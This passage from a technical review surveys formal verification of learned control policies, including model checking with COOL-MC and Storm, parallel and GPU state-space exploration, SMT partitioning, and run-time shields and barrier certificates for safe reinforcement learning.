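For the policy that always waits, the second equation becomes y = 0.01 + 0.99y, so y = 1 and x is 10 per cent. Waiting has a twentieth of the other action's immediate risk, but always waiting makes a crash more than four times as likely overall.

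A model checker can also leave the choice of action open and compute the lowest and highest crash probabilities over all policies, here 2.2 and 10 per cent. If the crash probability must be at most 15 per cent, every policy meets the requirement, and engineers don't need to examine the network. If the limit is 3 per cent, some policies meet it and others don't, so engineers have to know which policy the robot follows.

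### How the states multiply

Four objects on a grid of 100 cells can occupy 100⁴, or 100 million, combinations of positions. Pairing these with a five-state automaton gives 500 million product states, which take up 8 GB at 16 bytes each. A fifth object multiplies both figures by 100, to 50 billion states and 800 GB. Dividing the work perfectly among 100 machines would offset only one additional object.

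Volk and colleagues use the example of a children's game in which players harvest fruit before a raven arrives. With two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away, the model has 90 states. The full game, with four kinds and four pieces of each, has about 22,500.

The transitions usually take more memory than the states. One collision-avoidance task has about 1.08 million states and 110 transitions per state. At the same ratio, the model with 500 million states would have 55 billion transitions.

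### COOL-MC and the savings from a fixed policy

The collision-avoidance task comes from *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), which describes a tool that connects reinforcement learning to Storm. The tool starts from the initial state, runs the policy's network to find which action it chooses, and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. Storm then checks the resulting Markov chain.

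The tool uses only the network's output in each state, not its weights, so it works with any architecture. A larger network only makes each output slower to compute. However, the tool has to run the network separately on every reachable state, whereas bound propagation can cover a whole region of inputs in one calculation.

The table shows how much smaller the model becomes once the policy is fixed.

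| Task | States, any action | States, fixed policy | Transitions, any action | Transitions, fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Stock trading | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 |
| Crazy Climber (Atari) | 57,344 | 8,193 | 499,712 | 32,772 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |

The taxi's policy avoids 97 per cent of the states, but the collision-avoidance policy avoids only 7 per cent, probably because two obstacles move around the grid whatever the agent does. An agent and two obstacles on 100 cells have exactly a million combinations of positions, and all of them remain reachable. Fixing the policy removes the agent's choices but not the environment's randomness, so it reduces the number of states least when many other things move.

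The reduction in transitions still helped. Storm ran out of memory on the full 10 × 10 model but checked the Markov chain in under four minutes, after COOL-MC had spent 52 minutes building it. The check also succeeded on an 11 × 11 grid, where the chain had 1.77 million states, but failed on a 12 × 12 grid, where COOL-MC built a chain of almost three million states. These experiments ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, so a computer with more memory would handle larger grids, though each extra row and column adds more states than the last.

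### A treatment policy and several language models

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a medical benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records. The model has 717 states, nearly all of them groups of similar patient conditions, and 25 actions that combine doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Storm calculated that the survival probability in this model ranges from 63.3 per cent under the worst possible policy to 87.5 per cent under the best. The trained policy, a network with four layers of 512 neurons, reached the maximum.

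That result is less surprising given that Gross first trained the network to copy an optimal policy computed by Storm, then let it explore only actions that were equally good. Removing the network's 47 inputs one at a time and checking the chain again was more informative. It showed that the policy relied mainly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, rather than on the patient's condition. This does no harm in the model, where the policy is optimal, but it may not work for other patients.

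COOL-MC needs only an action for each state, so the policy can even be a language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) described each state in words, asked a model for an action and added the resulting transitions to the chain. They tested five open models with up to about 7 billion parameters, far beyond the size of any network in the network verification competition. But the largest chain they completed had only 691 states and took 11 minutes. One reasoning model took over four hours on a chain of 17 states, or about 15 minutes per state.

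Most of the language models performed badly. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice. Four of the five models had at least a 96 per cent probability of falling into the water, compared with 18 per cent for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never fell in, so it satisfied the safety property, but it could not reach the goal. The goal was six moves away, and the model's chain had only four states.

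Language models normally choose their words partly at random. The researchers fixed the random seed so that each model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. The results therefore don't cover the same model with a different seed or a reworded prompt.

### Proofs for runs of any length

A verifier can sometimes prove a property over time without listing the states. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, a tool that makes k copies of the network, one for each step. It adds constraints on how each input can follow from the previous one and passes the whole problem to the network verifier Marabou.

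In *bounded model checking*, the tool looks for a bad state within k steps of an initial state. This can find failures, but a failure may still occur at step k + 1. To prove that good states keep recurring, the tool uses *k-induction*, which looks for a sequence

x₁ → x₂ → … → x_k

that contains no good state and may start anywhere. If no such sequence exists, at least one of every k consecutive states is good, however long the system runs. If one does exist, it may begin in a state that the system never reaches, and the tool has to try a larger k.

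Amir and colleagues used this method on Aurora, a policy that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its network receives three measurements for each of the last ten decisions and has one hidden layer of 48 neurons. They proved in a few seconds, with k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if conditions remain excellent. Proving that it eventually lowers the rate if conditions remain poor took about 4.5 hours, with k = 5. The second property may be harder to prove, but 4.5 hours is surprisingly long for five copies of a network with about 1,500 parameters.

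Aurora is also unusually convenient to verify. The properties specify the network conditions, so the proofs need no model of the internet. Consecutive inputs share nine of their ten sets of measurements, so only some inputs can follow a given one. Because Aurora should recover from any situation, every state counts as an initial state, and k-induction can't produce spurious counterexamples from unreachable states.

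The tool also revealed a general fault in DeepRM, a policy that assigns computing jobs to processors and memory. An earlier version of the tool had found isolated cases in which DeepRM tried to start a job when no resources were free. Amir and colleagues proved that these cases were examples of a fixed bias: whenever the queue contains identical jobs, DeepRM ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the system is.

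Another way to cover runs of any length is to find an *invariant*, a safe set of states that the system starts in and never leaves, like REVEL's φ. Finding a useful invariant is undecidable in general, so in Amir and colleagues' method, the user chooses which inputs or outputs matter and a binary search looks for a threshold. For Aurora, they found a limit on how far the policy can cut its sending rate under excellent conditions. Although they call this an invariant, each query in the search covers a single decision, so the limit applies only to the next step.

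### Continuous states

COOL-MC needs a finite list of states, but a car's position and speed vary continuously. Dividing each variable into intervals soon becomes impractical, because ten intervals for each of 12 variables give a trillion boxes. Reachability analysis, which REVEL's verifier also performs, instead computes a simple set for each step that contains every state the system could be in, and checks that the set includes no unsafe state.

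A network and the physics it controls are often called a neural feedback loop. Marzari and colleagues describe a method by Everett and co-authors (2021) that uses linear bounds to compute the sets of states such a loop can reach. Plain intervals give much looser results, and the gap widens with every step. Suppose the next position is x′ = x + u, and the policy chooses u = −0.5x, so that each step halves the distance from zero. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies within about 0.001 of zero after ten steps, and linear bounds give this range correctly. A verifier that uses separate ranges for x and u adds [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5] after one step, and after ten steps its range extends to about 58 on either side of zero.

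Even linear bounds are inexact for a real network and nonlinear physics, and the errors accumulate. Marzari and colleagues note that the results become more conservative as the horizon grows. Splitting the initial set, as in branch and bound, helps but takes more computation.

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers of continuous systems, has a category for neural controllers. Its tasks include adaptive cruise control, pendulums and a quadrotor with 12 state variables, each over a fixed period. These tasks give developers some common test cases in a field that otherwise lacks standard benchmarks. Such tasks describe the state with a few physical quantities rather than camera images.

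### Neurosymbolic games

In most of the work so far, the network chooses the action. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) studies two agents that use networks only for perception and choose actions with a symbolic component. Each agent has finitely many internal states and actions, and its network converts the continuous state of the environment into one of finitely many *percepts*. Both agents act at the same time, chance may affect their next internal states, and the environment then moves to a new state.

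Their example has two cars looking for parking spaces in a square area. A network maps any position to one of 16 cells. The goal is to find the best result that one agent can guarantee against any behaviour of the other. The algorithm repeatedly updates the value V of each state:

V_new(s) = minimax over joint actions of [r(s, a) + β · expected V(s′)]

Here r is the reward, β is the discount factor, and "minimax" means that each agent plays as well as possible against the other.

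Because there are infinitely many states, the algorithm divides them into finitely many regions and stores one value per region. The initial regions depend on where the network's percept changes. At each update, the algorithm works backwards from the current regions to find which states lead into them, and divides the regions further where necessary. Yan and colleagues proved that the values converge to the true value of the game under certain conditions on the rewards and transitions.

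The method needs an exact finite description of which inputs produce each percept. This is feasible for a network that receives two coordinates, but nobody has such a description for a large network that processes camera images. The method also assumes that both agents know the full state. The computed strategy can therefore choose different actions at two positions that the car's network assigns to the same cell, and a car that knows only its percept could not follow that strategy. Yan and colleagues write that no general algorithm exists for games in which the agents see only part of the state.

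### Several agents

*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) defines neurosymbolic games for any number of players, but the zero-sum algorithm applies to more than two players only if they form two opposing teams. Checking a group of already trained policies is easier. In *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, Gross (2025) adds a state variable that records whose turn it is, and runs that agent's network. The networks then act as one policy, so COOL-MC can build a single Markov chain.

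Gross checked the end of a simulated Pokémon battle between two networks, each with four layers of 256 neurons. With the networks choosing the actions, the chain had 6,720 states, and the whole check took about seven minutes. When all actions were left open, memory ran out at 31.5 million states. COOL-MC did not finish checking a complete battle within 24 hours. In another game, where three agents collected coins on a 4 × 4 grid, the chain had about 200 states and the probability of a collision was 36 per cent.

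These agents take turns, see the full state and follow fixed policies. The result also depends on every agent's policy, so retraining one agent requires a new check. This matters most when an opponent may adapt. Checking a chain built from KataGo and one opponent would not reveal an attack by a different opponent. To cover all opponents, the checker would have to fix only KataGo's policy and leave the opponent's moves open. That amounts to computing KataGo's exploitability, which is impractical for Go.

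### Policies with memory

COOL-MC accepts only memoryless policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. Gross suggests handling memory by adding the relevant history to the state. If a treatment policy also considered the patient's two previous states, the sepsis model could have up to 717³ (about 369 million) states. Fewer of these states would be reachable, but their number would still grow with each step of memory.

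This doesn't work directly for a recurrent network, whose memory is a list of real numbers with practically unlimited possible values. Marzari and colleagues list a method by Carr and co-authors (2021) that uses finite-state controllers, which are policies with a limited number of memory states. A model checker can combine such a controller with the environment. But if engineers extract the controller from a recurrent network, the proof covers only the controller, just as a proof about a VIPER tree covers only the tree. Marzari and colleagues rate the method as only partly ready for use on trained policies.

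### Uncertain dynamics and sensors

Storm can also work with an *interval* Markov decision process, in which each transition probability has a range instead of a single value. Suppose the robot's chance of a crash when backing out of the doorway is between 10 and 30 per cent. Solving the two equations at both ends of the range puts the probability of a crash from s₀ between 1.1 and 3.2 per cent. The robot met a requirement of at most 3 per cent before, but now it might not. The method still needs a finite set of states, and its guarantee holds only if the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

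COOL-MC can also model uncertainty about what the agent observes, such as when a taxi's fuel gauge doesn't distinguish between levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, the tool allows every action that the policy would choose at any of the three. Storm then computes the best and worst outcomes. The range may be wide because the worst case can combine choices that no single faulty gauge would produce.

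Volk and colleagues also describe Storm's support for partially observable models, in which the agent sees only part of the state. Finding the best policy in such a model is much harder, because a good decision may depend on the whole history of observations. Checking a given memoryless policy is not much harder if the environment model includes the full state, because the checker can calculate what the agent would observe in each state and follow the action the policy chooses.

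### The symbolic component's own state

The symbolic part of an agent may also keep state, such as which step of a plan it has reached. If it is an automaton, a checker can include it in the product. If it is a program, engineers can write it as another module with its own variables in PRISM, the modelling language that COOL-MC uses. The model then runs the network and the symbolic part together. Gross's sepsis study did not test this, because its shield operated only during training and the final chain describes the network alone.

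The extra variables multiply the states again. A planner that stores five subtasks, each chosen from 20, can be in 3.2 million different states, even without counting those of the environment. Volk and colleagues warn that counters and lists without a fixed limit can make the number of states infinite, in which case the model builder never finishes unless it caps the number. Engineers can limit the length of a plan, but the proof then covers only agents that respect the limit.

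Verification is also harder when a component continues to learn. In the system by Lyu and colleagues, the planner's choices depend on numerical estimates of how well each subtask works, which change with experience. A checker can freeze the estimates and verify the agent at that moment. After the next update, however, the planner may choose another plan, and the old Markov chain no longer describes the agent.

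## How far parallel search can offset growing models

DIVINE, one of the two works that Acharya and colleagues wanted researchers to expand, is a model checker that handles large numbers of states by pooling many networked computers. According to *DiVinE* (Barnat, Brim and colleagues, 2010), it can analyse systems far too large for a sequential tool.

### How DIVINE divides the states

A model checker has to record which states it has found so that it doesn't explore them again. When 100 computers share that record, each needs a way to find the one that would hold a given state. DIVINE uses a hash function, which turns the description of a state into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same state. This number determines which computer stores the state.

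Each computer takes a state from its queue and computes its successors. It keeps those it owns and sends the rest to their owners. An owner discards any state it has already stored and queues the others. The search ends when all queues are empty and no messages are in transit.

Hashing spreads the states evenly across processes but usually separates a state from its successors. With p processes, a successor belongs to the same process as its predecessor with probability 1/p, so with 256 processes more than 99 per cent of successors have to be sent to another process. This would apply to nearly all of the 29 million transitions in the collision-avoidance chain from the previous section.

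DIVINE limits the time lost to communication by bundling states into larger messages and not making senders wait for replies. Verstoep, Bal and colleagues ran it on clusters at three sites in the Netherlands (*Efficient Large-Scale Model Checking*, 2008). It ran almost as fast across the three sites as on one cluster using the same network protocol, although messages between sites took up to 38 times as long.

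### Finding cycles without depth-first search

A model checker checks an LTL formula by looking for a run that violates it. For "always eventually in office 1", that is a route the robot could repeat forever without entering office 1. Such a route appears as a cycle through an accepting state in the product of the model and an automaton for the forbidden behaviour.

The usual sequential algorithms use depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up. They take time proportional to the size of the graph, but they rely on the order in which the search finishes with each state, which depends on everything visited earlier. Barnat, Bloemen and colleagues explain in *Parallel Model Checking Algorithms for Linear-time Temporal Logic* that computing this order for a fixed ordering of transitions is P-complete. Few researchers expect to find an algorithm that divides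 a P-complete problem efficiently among very many processors.

DIVINE therefore offers algorithms that can process states in any order. One of them, OWCTY, removes every state that no accepting state can reach, then every state with no remaining predecessor, and repeats both steps until neither removes anything. If any states remain, they contain an accepting cycle. Each computer can do this for its own states, but only after DIVINE has built the whole graph.

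MAP, another of DIVINE's algorithms, numbers the states and passes the highest number of any accepting state forward along the transitions. An accepting state that receives its own number lies on a cycle. A higher-numbered accepting state outside the cycle can prevent the state from receiving its own number. MAP then stops treating the higher-numbered state as accepting and starts another round. MAP can report a cycle before the whole graph has been built.

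Both algorithms can do more total work than depth-first search. On a graph with m transitions, OWCTY takes time proportional to h·m, where h is the length of the longest chain of groups of mutually reachable states. MAP can take time proportional to a²·m, where a is the number of accepting states. In practice, both usually finish within 50 rounds.

### Speed-ups on 256 cores

Verstoep and colleagues removed several inefficiencies from DIVINE's communication, which made it 30 to 50 per cent faster. They then measured how long DIVINE took to check a mutual-exclusion protocol, which lets only one process at a time use a shared resource. Efficiency is the speed-up divided by the number of cores.

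| Cores | MAP | Efficiency | OWCTY | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,052.5 s | 100% | 631.7 s | 100% |
| 64 | 23.0 s | 72% | 13.3 s | 74% |
| 128 | 13.1 s | 63% | 7.4 s | 67% |
| 256 | 8.9 s | 46% | 5.0 s | 49% |

MAP ran about 118 times as fast on 256 cores as on one. But the single-core runs used the same two algorithms, so the speed-up over a good depth-first search may be smaller. The problem was small for a cluster, though, and Verstoep and colleagues report that efficiency rises with problem size.

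Memory was a harder limit than time. The cluster's computers had 4 GB each, and the largest state space that OWCTY could build took 245 GB on 80 of them. Another state space needed more than 320 GB and did not fit. Distributing the search also uses memory, because computers have to store incoming messages until they can process them.

### Model checking on graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of cores but relatively little memory. *The fast and the capacious* (Wijs and Osama, 2024) presents GPUexplore 3.0, which saves memory by storing states as binary trees that share their common parts. When it runs on several GPUs, a hash function assigns each state to one of them, as in DIVINE. The table compares GPUexplore's speed, in millions of states per second, with that of LTSmin, a model checker for ordinary processors.

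| Model | States | LTSmin, 32 cores | 1 GPU | 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining philosophers | 14 million | 1.1 | 8.8 | 17.0 |
| Adding | 530 million | 20.0 | 144.0 | 93.7 |
| Elevator | 1,016 million | 8.5 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Timed mutual exclusion | 3,740 million | 12.0 | out of memory | 34.6 |

Four GPUs were at most 1.9 times as fast as one, and on some models they were slower. Wijs and Osama believe that faster connections between the GPUs would make the speed-up proportional to the number of GPUs. The additional memory was more useful than the additional speed. Seven models were too large for one GPU, but four GPUs completed every model, including the one with 3.7 billion states, which took less than two minutes.

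These runs explored the states without checking temporal formulas. *Hitching a Ride to a Lasso* (2024) adds an algorithm for checking LTL formulas to GPUexplore and reports that it proves systems correct up to 150 times as fast as LTSmin running on 32 cores. The results can vary widely, as they do for the elevator model.

*Swarm Model Checking on the GPU* describes Grapple, a tool that saves memory by running many small searches that follow different paths. Together, the searches probably cover nearly all the states. Grapple cannot confirm that they cover every state, so it can find failures but not prove that there are none.

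### Dividing an SMT problem

The simplest way to run an SMT solver in parallel is a *portfolio*, in which several copies work on the same problem with different settings or random seeds, and the first to finish gives the answer. This often helps, because small changes can greatly alter a solver's running time. But each additional copy tends to help less, because it saves time only if it finishes before all the others. In *Partitioning Strategies for Distributed SMT Solving*, Wilson, Noetzli and colleagues (2023) found that portfolios were still the best parallel approach despite many attempts to divide problems instead. Their hybrid, a portfolio that also includes divided problems, did significantly better.

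A solver can divide a problem by picking n statements and creating a separate case, or *cube*, for each of the 2ⁿ ways of making them true or false. If every cube is unsatisfiable, so is the original problem. The choice of statements affects how hard the cubes are to solve. In the earlier example about a car's speed and distance, splitting on v ≥ 25 simplifies both halves, while splitting on the car's colour would leave two problems as hard as the first.

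In *Parallel SMT Solving via Dynamic Partitioning, Core-Guided Pruning, and Backbone Detection*, Shapiro, Lerner and Bjørner (2026) let the solver Z3 choose its splits during the search. Each worker starts with a limit of 1,000 conflicts. If it reaches the limit without an answer, the program may split the cube on a statement involved in many recent conflicts, and the worker's next limit is 50% larger.

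When a worker proves a cube unsatisfiable, it also reports which of the cube's statements led to the contradiction. Suppose ten splits have produced 1,024 cubes and a contradiction follows from the first statement alone. The program can then close all 512 cubes that share this statement and stop any workers still working on them. Shapiro and colleagues report that their version beats both sequential Z3 and earlier parallel solvers on difficult problems from six categories of the 2025 SMT competition.

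### The hardware behind the network verifiers

Split-and-conquer verification of neural networks splits a problem into parts and gives them to different processors. GPU branch and bound instead computes the bounds for many parts in one batch. This suits GPUs, whose threads run in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction at the same time. Bound propagation applies the same matrix operations to every part, whereas the threads of an SMT search would soon need different instructions.

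In the 2025 network verification competition, teams could choose machines with or without a GPU. α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT second, both on a machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and one A10G GPU with 24 GB. PyRAT came third without a GPU, on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory. CORA and NNV finished behind PyRAT despite having the same GPU as the winner, though NNV used it only for its probabilistic method. A GPU evidently helps some methods more than others. Kaulen and colleagues gave each tool a single computer, so the results don't show how much a cluster would add.

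### What additional machines buy

Suppose a verifier has to examine 2ⁿ cases, each taking time c, and M machines share the work perfectly. The running time is

T = c · 2ⁿ / M

M machines can handle n + log₂ M binary splits in the time one machine needs for n. With 1,024 machines that is ten more splits, and another ten would take over a million machines. For a model checker whose variables have ten values each, 1,000 machines allow three more variables. In the worst case, a network with 10,000 undecided ReLUs that grows by 1 per cent needs 100 more splits, which would take about 10³⁰ machines to handle in the same time.

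Real speed-ups offset fewer binary splits than perfect scaling would. MAP's 118-fold speed-up on 256 cores offsets just under seven splits, while a 256-fold speed-up would offset eight. The best speed-up from using four GPUs instead of one is 1.9-fold, which offsets less than one split.

Parallel hardware therefore divides verification time by a constant, while that time grows exponentially with the size of the model. A constant speed-up can still make a proof practical. An engineer who changes the policy every week can't use a proof that takes 100 days on one computer, but a speed-up of 118 would reduce that to less than a day.

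### Why the worst case may be the wrong guide

The 2ⁿ figure is a worst case, and practical problems are often much easier. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, solved 46 per cent of the regular instances in the 2026 network verification competition. Model checking can also be easier in practice. Verstoep and colleagues cite studies in which up to 90 per cent of LTL properties lead to graphs that OWCTY can check in a single round. Competition results probably make hard cases look rarer than they are, because every instance has a time limit and, in 2025 at least, participants voted on the regular benchmarks.

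Tighter bounds can also save more time than a cluster. If they settle every part of a problem ten splits earlier, they save as much time as 1,024 machines would, apart from the extra time needed to compute them. They also make adding machines more useful. If only one in ten undecided ReLUs needs a split, n undecided ReLUs produce 2^(n/10) cases, and 1,024 machines can handle 100 more ReLUs in the same time instead of ten.

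A verifier can use structure in the problem to remove cases before examining them. Z3 does this with unsatisfiable cores, and COOL-MC does it with a learned policy. Fixing the policy in COOL-MC's stock-trading task shrank the model by a factor of 114, which is close to MAP's speed-up on 256 cores, but in the collision-avoidance task nearly all the states remained. Engineers usually can't predict such savings, but they can estimate fairly well how much another hundred computers will speed up a search that already splits well across machines.

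Several measurements allow a direct comparison between a better algorithm and more hardware:

- On the mutual-exclusion protocol, doubling MAP's cores from 128 to 256 cut its time from 13.1 to 8.9 seconds. Switching to OWCTY on the original 128 cores cut it to 7.4.
- On another protocol, which violated its specification, OWCTY had to build the whole 245 GB state space on 80 computers. MAP, on the same cluster, found the counterexample within a few seconds. It also found one in the model that was too large for OWCTY to build at all.
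- On the adding model, the fastest of six storage and scheduling designs for GPUexplore explored 131 million states per second on one GPU, and the slowest 48 million. In a separate test with a different type of GPU, going from one to four reduced the speed from 144 to 94 million.

α,β-CROWN's developers also say that a new method for discarding parts of a problem more than halved both the problem size and the running time when they verified certain stability certificates. Doubling the hardware could at best have halved the time.

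The second comparison depends on the specification being false. When a property holds, a model checker has to examine everything, and OWCTY is up to three times as fast as MAP. Parallel search can also speed up finding a fault more than proving that there are none. Barnat and colleagues note that random searches running side by side can find a bug more than p times as fast on p processors if the bad states are evenly spread, because one of the searches is likely to start near a bad state.

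### What a neurosymbolic agent would require

None of these explorers was designed for an agent that chooses its actions with a neural network. COOL-MC was designed for such agents, and it built its million-state chain at about 320 states per second on a laptop. GPUexplore's best speed is 450,000 times higher, but on a model without a network. Simply attaching a network to a fast explorer would leave most of the explorer's capacity unused.

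**Batched network evaluation.** GPUs can run a network on thousands of states at once, and α,β-CROWN and CORA already compute bounds in batches. A breadth-first explorer could supply such batches because it has many states waiting at any time, while a single depth-first search produces them one by one. The network would probably have to run as a separate step. Wijs and Osama found that even a more elaborate hashing method slowed GPUexplore down, apparently because its threads were already busy computing successors. None of the explorers described here combines breadth-first search with batched network evaluation.

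Batching helps less when the policy is a large language model. One reasoning model took 15 minutes per state in the earlier experiments. At that rate, 1,000 machines would take more than ten days to process a million states.

**Merging continuous states.** DIVINE and GPUexplore treat a state as already explored only if it exactly matches a stored one. With continuous variables, almost every state is new. Rounding would fix this but make the verifier unsound. The car from the first section can stop within its detector's range at 21.6 metres per second but not at 22.3, and both speeds round to 22. If the verifier stored the slower state first, it would discard the faster one as already explored and miss the crash.

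A sound explorer can instead store sets of states, such as boxes. Reachability tools already compute with such sets. The explorer may discard a new box that lies inside an old one, because it has already covered every run from the new box. It may also replace two boxes with a larger one that contains both, at the risk of reporting failures that can't happen.

Boxes are harder to distribute, because the hash of a new box doesn't show which computer stores the larger box around it. One solution is to assign boxes to computers by the discrete part of the state, such as the automaton's state, so that boxes that might overlap end up on the same computer. But if the automaton has only ten states, at most ten computers have work. Wijs and Osama mention a distributed algorithm for UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, so parallel exploration exists for one kind of continuous variable.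 However, clocks all advance at the same rate, which makes their sets of values much easier to describe than the motion of a car under a neural controller.

Assigning states to processors by hash gives each processor about the same number of states, which balances the work when all states take similar effort. But a planner may solve one state immediately and search for seconds on the next. The neural and symbolic parts can also run at very different speeds. If a GPU evaluates a million states per second and the planner needs 10 milliseconds per state, keeping up with the GPU would take 10,000 processor cores, unless many states share the same symbolic description and the explorer can reuse the planner's answers.

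Shapiro and colleagues use growing budgets to manage tasks of unknown length, and GPUexplore lets groups of threads claim new states when they run out of work. Each scheme balances one kind of work on one kind of processor. An explorer for a neurosymbolic agent would also have to decide how many states to hold back to fill a GPU batch while its planners wait for their next task.

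## Guarding the system at run time instead of proving the policy

Proofs about a network get harder as the network grows, and closed-loop proofs also get harder as the environment grows. Engineers can avoid much of this work by leaving the policy unverified and verifying a small guard that checks each action before the system carries it out. A rule about a self-driving car's stopping distance is as simple for a policy with ten billion parameters as for one with ten thousand, and retraining the policy doesn't invalidate a proof about the rule. Designers also only have to define what the car must never do, rather than what counts as good driving.

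In return, the guard has to run at every step of the system's operation and intervene while a safe action still exists. In REVEL, the guard is a symbolic policy that takes over when the network's action could take the system out of the safe set.

### Computing a shield from a game

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from two automata. One encodes the safety specification, and the other is an abstraction of the environment that describes what the agent may observe after each action. The abstraction can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, but it must allow for everything the real environment can do.

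Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The agent operates the valve and tries to save heating energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. Nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level, but the shield works without this information.

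The algorithm combines the automata into a game. At each step the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the specification automaton reaches its error state. To find the winning region W, from which the agent can avoid losing forever, the algorithm starts with all states except the error state. It removes every state in which some observation would leave the agent without an action leading to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing changes. In game state g, after observation l, the shield allows the actions

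{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where δ gives the next game state.

The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. A check of only the next second would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, and the agent would then have to break either the wear rule or the overflow rule.

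Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action and never lets the agent violate the specification. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction and all observations so far could then force a violation. Both results depend on the abstraction. If a faulty pipe delivered 3 litres per second, the shield would guarantee nothing, because any behaviour outside the abstraction counts as a win for the agent in the game.

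A shield that replaces unsafe actions after the agent chooses them also works with a finished policy that wasn't designed for one. If the shield is used during training, engineers have to decide what reward the agent gets when its action is replaced. A penalty teaches the agent to avoid unsafe actions, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy never chooses them. If the agent gets the reward for the replacement action, it has no reason to avoid unsafe actions. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

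### A braking shield

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. The policy chooses an action every half-second, and one option is to accelerate at 2 m/s². If it does, the car covers 10.25 metres before the next decision and reaches 21 metres per second, from which it needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The shield should therefore allow acceleration only if at least 54.35 metres of road are clear. In general, the clear distance d must satisfy

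d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

where v is the speed, T the time between decisions, a the chosen acceleration and b the braking rate.

The car needs 50 metres of clear road to hold its speed. With 52 metres, it may hold its speed or brake, and with 45 metres it has to brake. Below 40 metres no action prevents a collision, but the shield never lets the car get that close if the obstacle was visible in time.

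The formula is easy to check by hand, but the numbers in it are assumptions. If the road is wet and the car brakes at only 4 m/s², stopping from 21 metres per second takes 55.1 metres. A car that accelerated with exactly 54.35 metres of clear road would then hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. Engineers can put the lower braking rate into the formula, but the shield will require 65.4 metres of clear road before it allows acceleration, even on dry roads.

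### Switching to a verified backup controller

A Simplex architecture replaces the whole controller instead of a single action. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a learned controller normally runs the machine while a monitor tracks its state. When the monitor detects that the safety conditions may soon fail, it switches to a simpler, verified controller. This backup might brake a car or make a drone hover. It doesn't have to complete the task, so engineers can choose one that is easy to verify.

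The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. If the car's backup is full braking and the monitor checks every half-second, it must switch whenever less than 54.35 metres are clear, unless it also receives the learned controller's next action. A shield checks that action, so it would let the car hold its speed with 52 metres clear, while a Simplex monitor that checks only the state would already brake.

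Many systems have no such simple formula. Their monitors can use real-time reachability analysis, which has to finish within a fixed computing budget. Zheng and colleagues cite RusTReach, which combines this method with neurosymbolic reinforcement learning for navigation.

The proof that the backup is safe also depends on a model. Emergency braking prevents a collision with the obstacle ahead, but it may cause one with a following vehicle that the model left out.

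### Certificates

Solving a game requires a finite number of states. For continuous systems, engineers can look for a *certificate*, a function that assigns a number to each state and satisfies conditions that imply safe or stable behaviour over a whole run. Each condition involves at most one step, so engineers can check it without following the whole run. Below, x is the current state and x′ is the next state under the policy.

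A **barrier function** h proves that the system never enters an unsafe state. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state
- if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x′) ≥ 0

For the braking car, h = d − v²/10 works, provided the car starts with room to stop. Under full braking, d and v²/10 fall at the same rate, so h stays constant. With 54.35 metres clear at 20 metres per second, h is 14.35. Half a second of acceleration reduces it to exactly 0, so the braking shield amounts to a rule that h must never fall below zero.

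A **Lyapunov function** V proves that the system settles at a target state. It must be continuous, zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and its value V(x′) at the next state must be less than V(x) for every state x except the target. If each step halves the distance x from zero, V = x² works because it falls to a quarter of its value each time. When the conditions hold only in a limited region, engineers choose a level low enough that every state where V is below it lies inside the region, and they restrict the claim to those states. The system can't leave that set because V keeps falling.

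In random environments, demanding safety after every possible outcome often rules out every policy. A **supermartingale** is a function whose expected value never increases. To prove safety, V must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must satisfy

E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x)

in every other state. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x₀ is then at most V(x₀).

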